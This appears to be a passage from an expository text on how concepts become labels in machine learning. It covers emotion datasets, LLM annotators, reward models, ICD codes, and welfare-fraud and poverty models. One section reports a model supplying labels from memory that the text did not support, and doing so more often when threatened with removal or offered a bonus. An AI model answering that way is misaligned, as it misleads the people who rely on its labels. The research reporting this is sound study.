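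When developers train a model on single frames, each frame inherits the label of its whole clip, even if the label doesn't fit that frame. Thiering and colleagues show a clip labelled "very low" engagement because the student mostly looks away. The student appears attentive in one frame, so a model trained on that frame learns to associate an attentive-looking face with very low engagement.

The most common engagement label in DAiSEE is "very high" for women and "high" for men. Thiering and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have been biased or the women may really have been more engaged, and that it may be impossible to tell which. They still trained a model to give men and women similar distributions of scores. This is sensible if the annotators were biased, but it introduces an error if they were not. Self-reports or a short quiz after each lesson would have given an auditor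 some independent evidence.

Abedi's team collected a new dataset from 11 older adults in online heart-rehabilitation classes. Trained observers watched over 35 hours of video and marked each person as engaged or not, second by second. The best model reached 81% accuracy, but that figure can't be compared with results for DAiSEE because the people, the scale and the time span are all different. A model trained on students may misclassify older patients, whose faces and movements can show engagement differently.

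### Generated faces and forty categories

EmoNet-Face, Schuhmann and colleagues' dataset, avoids some of these problems by using synthetic faces, which show no real people. To get a longer list of emotions, the researchers scanned a 946-page handbook of emotion research and had the language model GPT-4 extract candidate words. After removing duplicates, they had 170 terms, which they grouped into 40 categories with help from psychologists. The categories include shame, longing and relief, but also pain, fatigue and intoxication, which are not usually considered emotions.

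Image generators then produced faces from written prompts, such as a request for a man of 30 who "seems to genuinely experience" amusement. The researchers varied age, gender and ethnic background (14 in all) in the prompts, which gave them much better control over who appeared than scraping would have. They labelled the images in three ways.

| Part | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
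| Big | 203,201 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model |
| Binary | 19,999 | People with psychology degrees, who judged whether a target emotion was present |
| HQ | 2,500 | Four such people per image, who rated all 40 categories from 0 to 7 |

These faces were generated from prompts, so no label can record a felt emotion. Labels can record only the emotion in the prompt or the emotion that people and models read in the face, and these often differ. In the binary part, only 11,018 of the 19,999 images passed the first two rounds of checks for the target emotion. The set of confirmed examples contains the faces that are easiest to read, because the researchers excluded images on which annotators disagreed.

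In the HQ part, average agreement between pairs of annotators was only 0.20 on a version of kappa that counts close ratings as partial agreement. A related measure ranged from 0.58 for elation to −0.08 for interest, which is worse than chance. Schuhmann and colleagues call the overall level moderate and attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces. That is plausible, but they didn't ask annotators to rate the same images twice, so inconsistency in individual annotators' ratings could also have contributed.

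They also report that their model performs at the level of human experts, meaning that it agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. That is a low standard when agreement is 0.20. For categories such as interest, the annotators' ratings provide almost no common standard for the model to meet.

Schuhmann and colleagues say their categories draw on the theory of constructed emotion, and they don't claim the categories are universal. But on that theory an observer needs to know the situation to judge an emotion, and their annotators saw only a still face. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and don't know how well models trained on generated faces will work on real ones. Generated faces may also be more stereotyped than real ones, because image generators learn from pictures that people have already captioned, and a longer list of emotions would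 not correct that.

### What could the labels be used for?

| What the label records | A use it could support | A use it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion word that observers chose for a face | Finding photographs in which people look happy | Deciding whether a job applicant or a suspect is angry |
| The mood tag that an author gave a post | Testing whether observers and programs miss some people's emotions | Diagnosing an individual |
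| An observer's rating of engagement in a video | Alerting a teacher that many students have looked away | Grading a student's effort or understanding |
| Ratings of a generated face | Designing animated characters whose expressions people can read | Inferring what a real person feels |

EU law already bans some of the last column's uses at work and in education, but the same measurement problem arises in a shop or a police station. To support a claim that a system detects feelings, a developer would need self-reports from the kind of people it will observe, in the situations where it will observe them. The developer would also have to report how often the system detects an emotion that people say they did not have.

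Developers could also change the target variable and label facial movements directly, which Barrett and colleagues argue is what existing products detect. In the Facial Action Coding System, trained coders record visible actions without saying what they mean. "Lowered brow" would be a correct label for Nadia whether she was angry or concentrating. Experts' agreement on individual actions approaches 0.80. Software was less dependable on everyday pictures, with accuracy below 83% in a 2017 competition of 38 programs, but an auditor can check a disputed label by looking at the picture again.

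## What changes when language models define concepts and write labels?

Language models now do much of the work that the newspaper gave to its editors and to Ana and Tom. A model can draft the definition of a concept, apply a definition to items, or generate items together with their labels. In each role, developers can easily record the full instructions, the model version, the settings and every answer. They cannot as easily determine which meaning the model used when the instructions allowed more than one. A developer can ask the model to explain a label, but the reply is also generated text and may not describe what produced the label.

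| Role | Easy to record | Hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the definition | The request, the sources retrieved, every draft | Why the definition makes some distinctions and omits others |
| Applying the definition | The prompt, model version, settings and each label | Which meaning filled a gap in the definition |
| Generating items and labels | The request behind each item | Why some kinds of item never appear |

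### Drafting a definition

Writing an explicit definition takes time, which is one reason teams skip it. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a language model could make this step faster. They designed a standard format, the concept specification, which breaks a concept into patterns that each describe one way it appears in text. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric is text that refers to a TARGET GROUP and conveys a HATE EXPRESSION toward it. The capitalized terms are slots, each with a list of possible values. A hate expression, for instance, can be a slur, a negative stereotype or a comparison with animals or disease. A pattern also includes definitions of its key terms and citations for the theories behind it.

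This format makes omissions easier to see. For example, if the newspaper's editors had listed "condescension" as a value, they would have had to explicitly delete it to leave it out.

The researchers used OpenAI's o3 model in two ways. In the zero-shot method, a single prompt explained the task, the format and the criteria for a good definition. The multi-agent method divided the work among several instances of the model. One wrote a report on the research literature. Others played a panel of experts, which for hate-based rhetoric had eleven members, including a human-rights lawyer and a content moderator. Another instance, acting as moderator, merged the panel's proposals over several rounds. One instance then drafted the specification and another scored it against the criteria, and they repeated this to improve the draft.

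For comparison, the researchers put definitions from published papers into the same format. They did all this for hate-based rhetoric and "digital empathy" (the empathy in an AI system's replies). An expert then scored each specification from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: zero-shot | Hate: published | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: zero-shot | Empathy: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
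| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Connection to observable text | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Traceable decisions | 3 | – | 4 | 2 | – | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| Relevance to those concerned | 4 | – | 2 | 4 | – | 4 |

The last three rows rate the documents behind each specification, and the zero-shot method doesn't produce these documents. Only one expert rated the results for each concept. Both experts co-authored the paper, although they hadn't helped to generate the specifications, and they could often tell from the style which method had been used. The scores are two people's opinions, but each expert spent about 15 hours on the work and identified specific faults.

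Some of these faults would cause trouble for annotators. One specification defined target groups by a list of protected characteristics, but the slot's values omitted some of them and added migration status. Another definition was circular, explaining race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. A third reduced emotional support to a search for phrases such as "here for you". The multi-agent specifications scored 1 for clarity on both concepts even though an agent had already checked the drafts against the same criteria, so a model's approval is a poor substitute for human review.

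The multi-agent method also logged its simulated discussions, but each log was over a hundred pages long, and the experts could not check all of it. They rated the method's decisions as less traceable than those in the published papers. A shorter list of the rejected options, with reasons, would be more useful to an auditor.

Agarwal's team also measured how much one specification reveals about another, which they call information recoverability. GPT-5.4 labelled the same texts under each specification, using 2,000 social media posts for hate-based rhetoric and 764 conversation excerpts for empathy. A simple statistical model then tried to predict the labels under one specification from those under another:

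recoverability = 1 − (uncertainty left after prediction ÷ original uncertainty)

For example, a value that applies to half the posts has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the prediction leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty, recoverability is 0.4. A score of 1 means the first specification contains all the distinctions in the second, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them at all.

For hate-based rhetoric, the multi-agent specification predicted the zero-shot one with a score of 0.505, but the reverse was 0.391, which suggests that the zero-shot specification makes coarser distinctions. For empathy, the two AI-written specifications predicted each other at 0.277 and 0.317, while every comparison with the published one scored between 0.124 and 0.172. The measure shows how similar two definitions are, but not which is better. The similarity between the AI-written definitions is also weak evidence for either,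 since the same model wrote both. Some of the low scores may come from noisy labels, because a second model's labels agreed only moderately with GPT-5.4's (average kappa of 0.52).

The study did not test whether the specifications lead to better annotation. Models may also miss the less obvious parts of a concept. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified 300 items of qualitative research and found that most automated systems summarize texts or sort them into themes. Few reliably infer what people leave unsaid, and the insult in the remark about recipes is unsaid. Agarwal and colleagues recommend their specifications only as a starting point for people to revise, and they warn that simulated experts can't replace the communities concerned.

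### Does the model follow the definition?

A model can give the expected label without using the definition in its prompt, because it already associates a meaning with the label's name. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the definition from that of the name by attaching definitions to the wrong names. If the definition of a march appears under the name "rally", a model that follows the definitions should label a report of a march "rally".

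The researchers tried ten such rearrangements on 1,000 documents from each of three political datasets, using Mistral-7B, a small open model.

| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the usual meaning of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

The remaining answers were invalid or matched neither meaning. Training two small models on human-labelled examples made them more accurate on the original task but mostly strengthened the usual meanings. High accuracy against old labels is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a revised definition.

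Swapping definitions is a much bigger change than most revisions, and larger models may follow instructions better. But the models in the experiment followed the new definitions much more often when the examples in the prompt used them too. This suggests that if the newspaper decides sarcasm can be an insult, it should relabel the examples in its prompt as well as rewrite the rule.

Guidelines written for people can also depend on unstated knowledge. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) describes a model that used human guidelines to find names of diseases. The model tended to skip "adenomatous polyposis coli", which names both a disease and a gene. The human annotators had counted it as a disease, although experts labelling the same texts today might well choose "gene". A developer who saw only the accuracy score could mistake this difference in scope for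 carelessness.

Researchers can detect some labelling problems without having correct labels to compare against. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes two such tests. The first gives a model a definition copied from its own prompt and asks for the matching label. The second changes the order of the categories to see whether the model's labels change. The small models in that study mostly passed the first test, but the order of the categories affected the labels from all of them.

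### When the text contains no answer

The item being labelled can also lack the information needed to label it. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three current models to label a person's occupation, age, country and gender using only a short text. Some texts gave none of this information, saying only, for example, that the person had joined a choir, so the correct label was "cannot determine". They inserted the names of 995 public figures into the texts and compared the results with those for unfamiliar names.

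When a text contradicted what a model had learned in training about a famous person, all three models followed the text. When the information was missing, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes supplied it from its training. It gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it gave the same occupation to a person with an invented name. The differences were 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't do this.

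GPT-5.6 Luna supplied some labels from memory, and 98.6% of these were true of the celebrity. Checking them against an encyclopedia would therefore have confirmed nearly all of them, even though the text supported none. Such labels make short texts look more informative than they are, but only when the model recognizes the person.

Putting pressure on the model in the prompt made the problem worse. A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed raised the rate of these labels by 8.7 points, and a promised bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4 points. Human crowdworkers also guess more when they fear losing pay. Hiding the name or reminding the model that the person might only share a celebrity's name eliminated the problem, but both remedies had some drawbacks for labelling gender.

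The experiment also shows that model annotators are easier to test repeatedly than human ones. Wang and Song could rerun a text with only the name changed, and they used 121,594 different prompts for each model. Human annotators would have remembered the text and grown tired.

### Do models agree with people?

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared 13 models with three human coders on tasks from 14 political science studies. The models and coders labelled the same 100 texts per study with the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

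In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, their agreement averaged 0.61, and their agreement with the models was between 0.47 and 0.64 for all but the oldest model. In the other seven studies, agreement among people was only 0.28, and their agreement with those same models was between 0.29 and 0.44. Models and people also tended to struggle with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that label quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

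That conclusion depends on who the human coders were. The three authors did the coding, with no practice or discussion, so a trained team might have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped write the instructions, but the results were similar with original instructions from three other studies. The comparison shows that recent models can apply a page of instructions about as reliably as careful people who have only that page, but it doesn't show that either group's labels measure the intended concept.

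In one study, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the instructions helped both people and models. Agreement among people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached 0.54 or more. However, two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people review the texts on which models disagree, because these are the most likely to expose a gap in the rules. If some texts remain ambiguous, a researcher can report a range. Suppose 400 of the newspaper's 10,000 comments are clearly abusive and another 300 could reasonably be labelled either way. The share of abusive comments then lies between 4%, if none of the 300 are counted as abusive, and 7%, if all of them are.

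### How labels change a study's conclusions

Social scientists often use labels to compare groups, so it matters whose texts a model mislabels. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao gave an early warning about this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023). They studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 then labelled interviews using detailed instructions and examples.

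For many of the 19 categories, the models' errors were related to the speaker's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex or education. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions more often than hosts. In ChatGPT's labels, hosts expressed them more often, but the difference was not significant. Small models trained on the sociologists' labels made errors related to the speaker's characteristics in only one category.

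*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show why overall accuracy doesn't prevent this. In the simulation, a drug increases the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on a statistical scale. Three imaginary annotators look for the side effect in patients' notes.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses more cases among patients on the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
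| Misses more cases among other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the estimate closest to the truth. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous.

Yang and Wang found similar differences in real studies. In a trial of a reading programme, the effect on children's essays was 0.44 when measured with human graders' scores, and between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight language models. In a study of Russian state television, some models' labels supported the original finding that officials got credit for good economic news, while other models' labels suggested that officials got blamed for bad news.

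Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured this risk more widely in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, usually by missing a real effect. Labels from the smallest models led to a wrong conclusion for about half.

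A dishonest researcher could do much worse, producing a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Yet differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in accidental errors. Small differences are enough for cheating because the researcher can pick whichever result crosses the threshold for significance.

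### What newer models do

Newer models have not removed the problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in a chapter in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, examined tweets by members of the US Congress. Republicans' tweets appeared slightly less uncivil than Democrats' when humans labelled them, but more uncivil under all ten combinations of language model and prompt. Eight of those ten results were statistically significant. In a second dataset, on political threats, GPT-5.5's labels gave almost the same result as human labels, but a researcher could not have known in advance which dataset would show this agreement.

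Unfamiliar language also remains difficult for language models. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 interview answers on which GPT-5.4's ratings differed most from people's. In 19 of them, speakers used terms from their own culture or work without explaining them, such as a Marine's "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war). Because the researchers selected the worst cases, this count doesn't show how often such errors occur. Neither study used the refugee interviews, so it is unknown whether current models would repeat the errors of 2023.

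A random sample of human labels can correct the errors. For a simple percentage, the correction is

corrected share = model's share + average of (human label − model's label) in the sample

Suppose a model marks 12% of the newspaper's comments as abusive. In a random sample of 500 comments, the model marks 60 and people mark 40. The difference is 20 comments, or 4% of the sample, so subtracting 4 percentage points from the model's 12% gives a corrected share of 8%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used a more general version of this correction, called design-based supervised learning, which brought every estimate close to the one from human labels.

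But the correction makes the estimate less precise. Human labels for a tenth of the congressional tweets gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide on their own. Adding labels from the best single model widened it to 0.30, and adding those from the worst widened it to 0.46. Combining three open models brought it back to about 0.25, so the researchers would have learned as much here from the human labels alone. Models are more useful when their errors are small or when there are too few human labels to answer the question.

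### What should researchers disclose?

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera distinguish three properties that people often confuse. A result is replicable if the same model and data produce it again, robust if other reasonable models give similar results on the same data, and reproducible if the same model gives similar results on new data. Because a language model's output can vary between runs, they propose running the model several times and reporting the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if its results fall within a range fixed in advance, such as two standard deviations.

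Labels can get similar scores in every run without being good. One model scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs on a measure where 1 is perfect.

They also recommend a standard order for prompts: the task, a definition of each category, signs that a text belongs in it or doesn't, rules for borderline cases, and the format of the answer. They advise researchers to publish the final prompt along with the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs and the date of access. They prefer models whose weights anyone can download, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

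Their list includes a summary of the other prompts the researcher tried. Like a list of rejected target variables, this summary should include whether the researcher had seen any results before choosing. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the prompt was chosen in advance or because it gave a significant result.

### Generating the items as well

A developer with too few examples can have a model write more. The newspaper could request 500 comments that demean a reader without an open insult, then label them all abusive. Each label would then record what the newspaper requested, which may differ from what the model produced. In the dataset of generated faces described earlier, only 11,018 of 19,999 images passed the first two checks for the requested emotion.

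Generated examples may also cover too narrow a range. The model might write hundreds of comments about women and kitchens but none about disabled people, and annotators who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong. The editors would have to compare the generated comments with real ones to detect the gap.

Ashwin and colleagues tried a more cautious method. They had language models reword interview answers that sociologists had already labelled, keeping the meaning, and added the new versions to the training data. The average score was 0.541 with ChatGPT's versions and 0.542 without them. This was a 2023 model, and later ones may produce more varied text, but rewording an answer can't add an opinion that nobody in the sample expressed.

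Examples written for the purpose are safer in tests. Wang and Song knew the right label for each of their texts because they had decided what information to include. A model could also write the matched pairs of comments described earlier. The newspaper should keep these pairs separate from real comments and record which model wrote them, so that nobody later mistakes them for evidence of what readers post.

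### How "helpful" becomes a score

Developers of chat assistants also have to turn a concept into labels. They want an assistant to be helpful, so they show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The label is the rater's choice. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. If r is the score, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

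P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%.

Here too, the score is a proxy for a rater's choice, and the choice is a proxy for helpfulness. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. One answer is long and confident, while the other asks about the doses. A rater who picks the long answer may like its detail or tone, or may believe it is correct without being able to check. The label is the same in each case, so the reward model may learn to favour length or confidence.

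*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early and well-documented example. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so readers can seldom tell from the data where others would have disagreed. OpenAI also changed the instructions, asking contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

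Developers have since put more of the concept in writing. For *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic gave a model two answers and a written principle about avoiding harm, and used the model's choice as the label. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict.

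A rubric turns such principles into separate checks. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI broke its policy on refusals into short statements, such as whether an answer contains an apology or judges the user. A model graded each statement, and the researchers added the weighted grades to the reward model's score:

total score = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × grade 1) + (weight 2 × grade 2) + …

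For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical answers, OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a model decides whether an answer meets it.

Rubrics give an auditor much more to examine than a choice between two answers does. If developers keep the separate grades, the auditor can see that an answer lost points for judging the user and can ask people to grade the same answer. But the grading model may still apply the ordinary meaning of "judging" instead of the developer's. A missing criterion is harder to notice than a bad grade. If the rubric has no criterion about asking for the doses, the long, confident answer about the two medicines can earn full marks.

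## Does the method carry over to other classification systems?

Most of the seven steps for tracing ImageNet also work for disease codes, welfare-fraud scores and poverty estimates. Auditors have to adapt the steps when a system has no training labels, when people change in response to their classification, or when several companies supply the system's parts.

### Disease codes

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the list of codes that countries use to count causes of death and that hospitals use to record diagnoses. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined its history in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). The ICD began as a list of causes of death that the French statistician Jacques Bertillon presented in 1893. According to Bowker and Star, the early list had about 200 entries because that was how many lines fitted on the large census sheets of the time. The World Health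 Organization took over the list in 1948 and added illnesses and injuries that people survive.

Death certificates show how administration shapes a label. Suppose a woman with diabetes develops kidney failure, catches pneumonia and dies. Her doctor writes down the chain of causes, and a coder applies international rules to pick the "underlying cause", the disease or injury that started the chain. Most mortality statistics count only that cause. She counts as a diabetes death if the doctor traces the chain back to diabetes, but as a pneumonia death if the doctor writes only "pneumonia". Doctors have also sometimes left out causes that carry a stigma, such as suicide or syphilis.

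Bowker and Star describe the list as a compromise among people who wanted different things from it. Statisticians needed stable categories to compare countries and decades, while doctors wanted more detail about their patients. Cases that fit no specific category went into residual ones, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". In their chapter on tuberculosis, Bowker and Star also point out that a code describes a patient at one moment, although the disease and the patient's life both changed over months or years in a sanatorium.

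Developers of medical models now often use these codes as ground truth, because hospitals have millions of them. In the United States, hospitals record codes largely to bill insurers. A diabetes code therefore means that someone recorded diabetes for a particular visit, and usually, but not always, the patient has it. Patients who have diabetes but haven't been tested for it have no diabetes code.

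An auditor can recover the definitions and versions of diagnosis codes more easily than those of ImageNet's labels, since health authorities publish both. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals switched from codes based on the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases to codes based on the tenth, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to nearly 70,000. A model trained on records from before and after that date could register the change of codes as a change in patients' health. How the codes were applied is harder to trace, because thousands of hospitals assign them and few record why they chose one code over another. To check the labels, an auditor can ask doctors to diagnose a sample of patients from their notes and test results without seeing the codes.

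### Fraud scores in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients from 0 to 1 for their risk of fraud. Each year the city selected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients for investigation, which could include a request for bank statements or a home visit to count toothbrushes. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists spent two years obtaining the model and its code. The city also sent them the training data by mistake, but without the labels.

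The label covered more than fraud. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a case counted as unlawful if the benefit did not match the person's actual situation. Someone who forgot to report a new flatmate could get the same label as someone who hid a job. The city told the journalists that it wanted to correct benefits that were too high or too low, so some people with the label may have been underpaid.

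The city chose people to investigate at random, after anonymous tips, by theme (for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood) or with the model itself. It retrained the model every year on the results, so each new version learned partly from cases that an earlier version had picked. About half the people in the training data had the "unlawful" label, compared with about 21% of those the city chose at random. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people), although age was the model's most important input.

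As with the police searches described earlier, the choice of cases can skew a model's results even when every label is correct. If checks prompted by tips about women find problems more often than checks on all the young men in a neighbourhood, the model will rate women as riskier, even if both groups receive the wrong benefit equally often.

Braun and colleagues tested the model by changing characteristics in the training data and comparing the scores. People were about 2.2 times as likely to score above the high-risk threshold with poor Dutch as with good Dutch, and 1.25 times as likely if they were women. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother, people were more than five times as likely to score above the threshold as when every record described a single Dutch man. These tests show what raised a score, but without the labels the journalists could not find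 out whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection, so if random checks find 21 cases in every 100, checks guided by the model would find about 32.

Another way to trace the system is to start from its inputs. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) compares a list of the model's 315 inputs, taken from a city alderman's letter, with the history of Dutch welfare policy. The inputs included the number of a person's children, a mother's age at her first birth and the length of her relationship. The researchers connect these to decades of policy that judged mothers, and migrant mothers in particular, by their family life. They argue that a city can do this kind of analysis before it launches a system, when tests like the journalists' are often difficult.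 The analysis is a good early warning, but the list gives each input's importance without showing whether it raises or lowers the score, and a resemblance to old policy doesn't prove that the input was included because of that policy.

The list also reveals a mistake in the public record. According to the Algorithm Register, the algorithm did not process age or health status, but in the alderman's letter, age ranks first and the number of days a person was excused from job-seeking for medical reasons ranks thirteenth. The register's English text is a machine translation, so an auditor should check the Dutch. The city removed the medical input in 2021 but kept age. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 investigation by the city's audit office, had already found that nobody could trace how the developers settled ethical questions.

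In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city then proposed to train a new model only on people it had picked at random for investigation, so that biases in its earlier selection methods would not carry over. Investigators would not know how a person had been selected, which would also keep their expectations from influencing the label. The plan would have corrected how people were chosen but not how "unlawful" was defined. The city later abandoned the new model because it could not rule out that inputs such as language skills were proxies for people's origins.

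### Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" label

Amsterdam took more care over fairness but used a vaguer label. Its model, Smart Check, predicted which welfare applications were "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. An application can be worth investigating and still be correct. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a city adviser gave figures showing that more than half of investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

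| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| What a positive label records | An investigator found that the benefit did not match the person's situation | Staff judged that the application merited investigation |
| Source of the training data | Random checks, tips, themes and earlier versions of the model | About 3,400 past investigations |
| Positive labels in the training data | About 50% | More than 50% |
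| Comparison | About 21% in random checks | About 7% flagged by staff in ordinary work |

The city tested the model on about a year of past applications and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch and 25.9% of Dutch applicants. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6% against 33.3%). The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It retrained the model with less weight on non-Western applicants labelled investigation worthy and more on those labelled not worthy. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants then almost disappeared.

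In a 2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 new applications, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people for investigation than staff had, without being noticeably better at choosing them. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to its caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis.

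Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. Investigation-worthy cases were far too common in the training data, which made the threshold for a flag too low and probably caused part of the general decline in performance. More important for the trace, every error rate here treats an investigator's judgement as the truth. Reweighting changes how much each label counts, but not what it means. The city also could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets, so part of the record is already lost.

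Amsterdam consulted the people concerned through its Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop inputs such as age, but then rejected the whole project. It wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Comparing error rates can't answer that objection, because it concerns whether the city should be making these predictions at all.

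### Poverty as a wealth index

Poverty surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers train models to estimate poverty from satellite images or phone records. In a 2015 study, Joshua Blumenstock and two colleagues phoned about 900 mobile subscribers in Rwanda, asked what they owned, and combined the answers into a wealth index. They trained a model to predict the index from call records. Across districts, its predictions correlated at 0.916 with a similar index from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large international survey programme.

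Such an index is a weighted sum:

index = w₁ × (has a television) + w₂ × (has a car) + …

A statistical procedure sets the index's weights to capture as much of the variation between households as possible, so nobody decides how much the lack of a television has to do with hardship. The index also changes slowly. If a drought ruins a family's harvest, the family may go hungry while its score stays the same, because it still has its house and television.

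The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug points out in *AI Operationalism* that this suits the models' purpose badly. Their developers promise up-to-date estimates for policymakers, but the index mostly reflects long-term wealth, cannot be compared across countries or years, and is not especially common in development policy. It is popular in machine learning because the data are free and because phone records and satellite images predict possessions better than income or spending. Even so, Blumenstock's paper and many later ones describe their models as predicting "poverty".

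Mussgnug argues that calling an asset index "poverty" can also have a strategic function, though critics usually put it down to naivety. Governments want to reduce poverty, so a model that predicts "poverty" looks relevant to them, whereas people may ask why anyone needs a model that predicts "an asset index". He observes that researchers seem to blur the difference between measure and concept most when they predict convenient measures, and less when they predict ones that development experts designed with care. He also argues that a lack of philosophical expertise cannot explain the wording, because researchers could avoid any philosophical debate by naming the index.

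He does not accuse anyone of planning to deceive. His evidence is a set of examples, not a count. He says little about a third explanation, which is that researchers who follow a famous paper may copy its vocabulary along with its target out of habit.

Mussgnug places the practice in a tradition called operationalism. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as the steps for measuring a length. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already said that intelligence is what the tests test. The philosopher Uljana Feest gives a more generous reading, in which early psychologists defined terms only provisionally so that they could start experiments on something they did not yet understand. Mussgnug thinks machine learning could use provisional definitions in the same way in new fields. He sees less need for them in the case of poverty,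 which people have been discussing since Aristotle and Confucius.

Equating a concept with its measure shuts out criticism of the measure. If "poverty" means whatever the index measures, a villager who objects that the index misses hunger is talking about something other than poverty. Economists came to study other kinds of deprivation partly because Amartya Sen and others refused to equate poverty with low income.

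### Is a gap always a fault?

Every label leaves something out, so a gap between concept and label is not a fault in itself. Recording only one underlying cause for the old woman's death omits her kidney failure and her pneumonia, but it gives every country a comparable count in which each death appears once. Amsterdam's label would be reasonable for planning how many investigators to hire, but it is poor evidence of who is dishonest.

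Mussgnug explains the practice of equating poverty with a metric more than he defends it, but researchers can defend it if they state it openly and limit it to one purpose. He cites a 2017 paper that explicitly defines "poverty" throughout as a particular international index. Readers of that paper know what the word means and can object to the choice. The defence is strongest when an institution's own rule uses the metric. If a law gives cash to every household below a certain index score, a model that predicts the score is predicting eligibility, and anyone who thinks the index misses the poor is objecting to the law.

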